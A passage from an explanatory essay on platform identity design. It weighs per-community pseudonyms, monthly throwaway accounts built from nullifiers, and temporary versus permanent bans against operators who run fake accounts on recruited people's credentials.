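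Allowing each person one separate name per community does the least harm to anonymous speech if the platform mainly wants to prevent one party from dominating a discussion. The Zurich accounts all posted in the same community, so this rule would have restricted them as much as a site-wide limit. However, it makes false biographies harder to expose, because readers can't see that someone who claims to be a trauma counsellor in one community claims to be a landlord in another. It also doesn't help someone who wants to ask about abuse in a community where her partner knows which name she uses.

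A monthly throwaway account would help her. Her phone could create one by computing a second nullifier that includes the month, while the code for her main account stayed the same. The platform could reduce the risk of abuse by barring throwaways from voting and limiting each to a single discussion. An operator could still use them to post invented testimony, but 100 recruits would supply at most 100 throwaways a month.

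### When a person can't start again

Today, someone who loses an account can usually open another, even if the rules forbid it. That helps spammers, but also people banned by mistake and people who behaved badly at 17 and want a fresh start at 25. A permanent nullifier would take this chance away from all of them.

Even rare mistakes would add up if bans were permanent. Suppose a platform with ten million human users wrongly bans one in 1,000 of them each year and never corrects the error. After ten years, nearly 100,000 people would be shut out. If bans lapsed after a year, about 10,000 would be shut out at any time.

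Temporary bans would also let AI operators reuse credentials. The operation in the earlier example runs 10,000 accounts, each on a different person's credentials, and loses a tenth of them to bans each month. If bans lasted a year, it could return to people whose bans had expired, so a pool of 10,000 + 12 × 1,000 = 22,000 people would be enough to keep it going indefinitely without new recruits.

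Recruiting and paying 22,000 people is still difficult, so a platform could let most bans expire without losing much protection. It could reserve permanent bans for serious offences that a person has reviewed.
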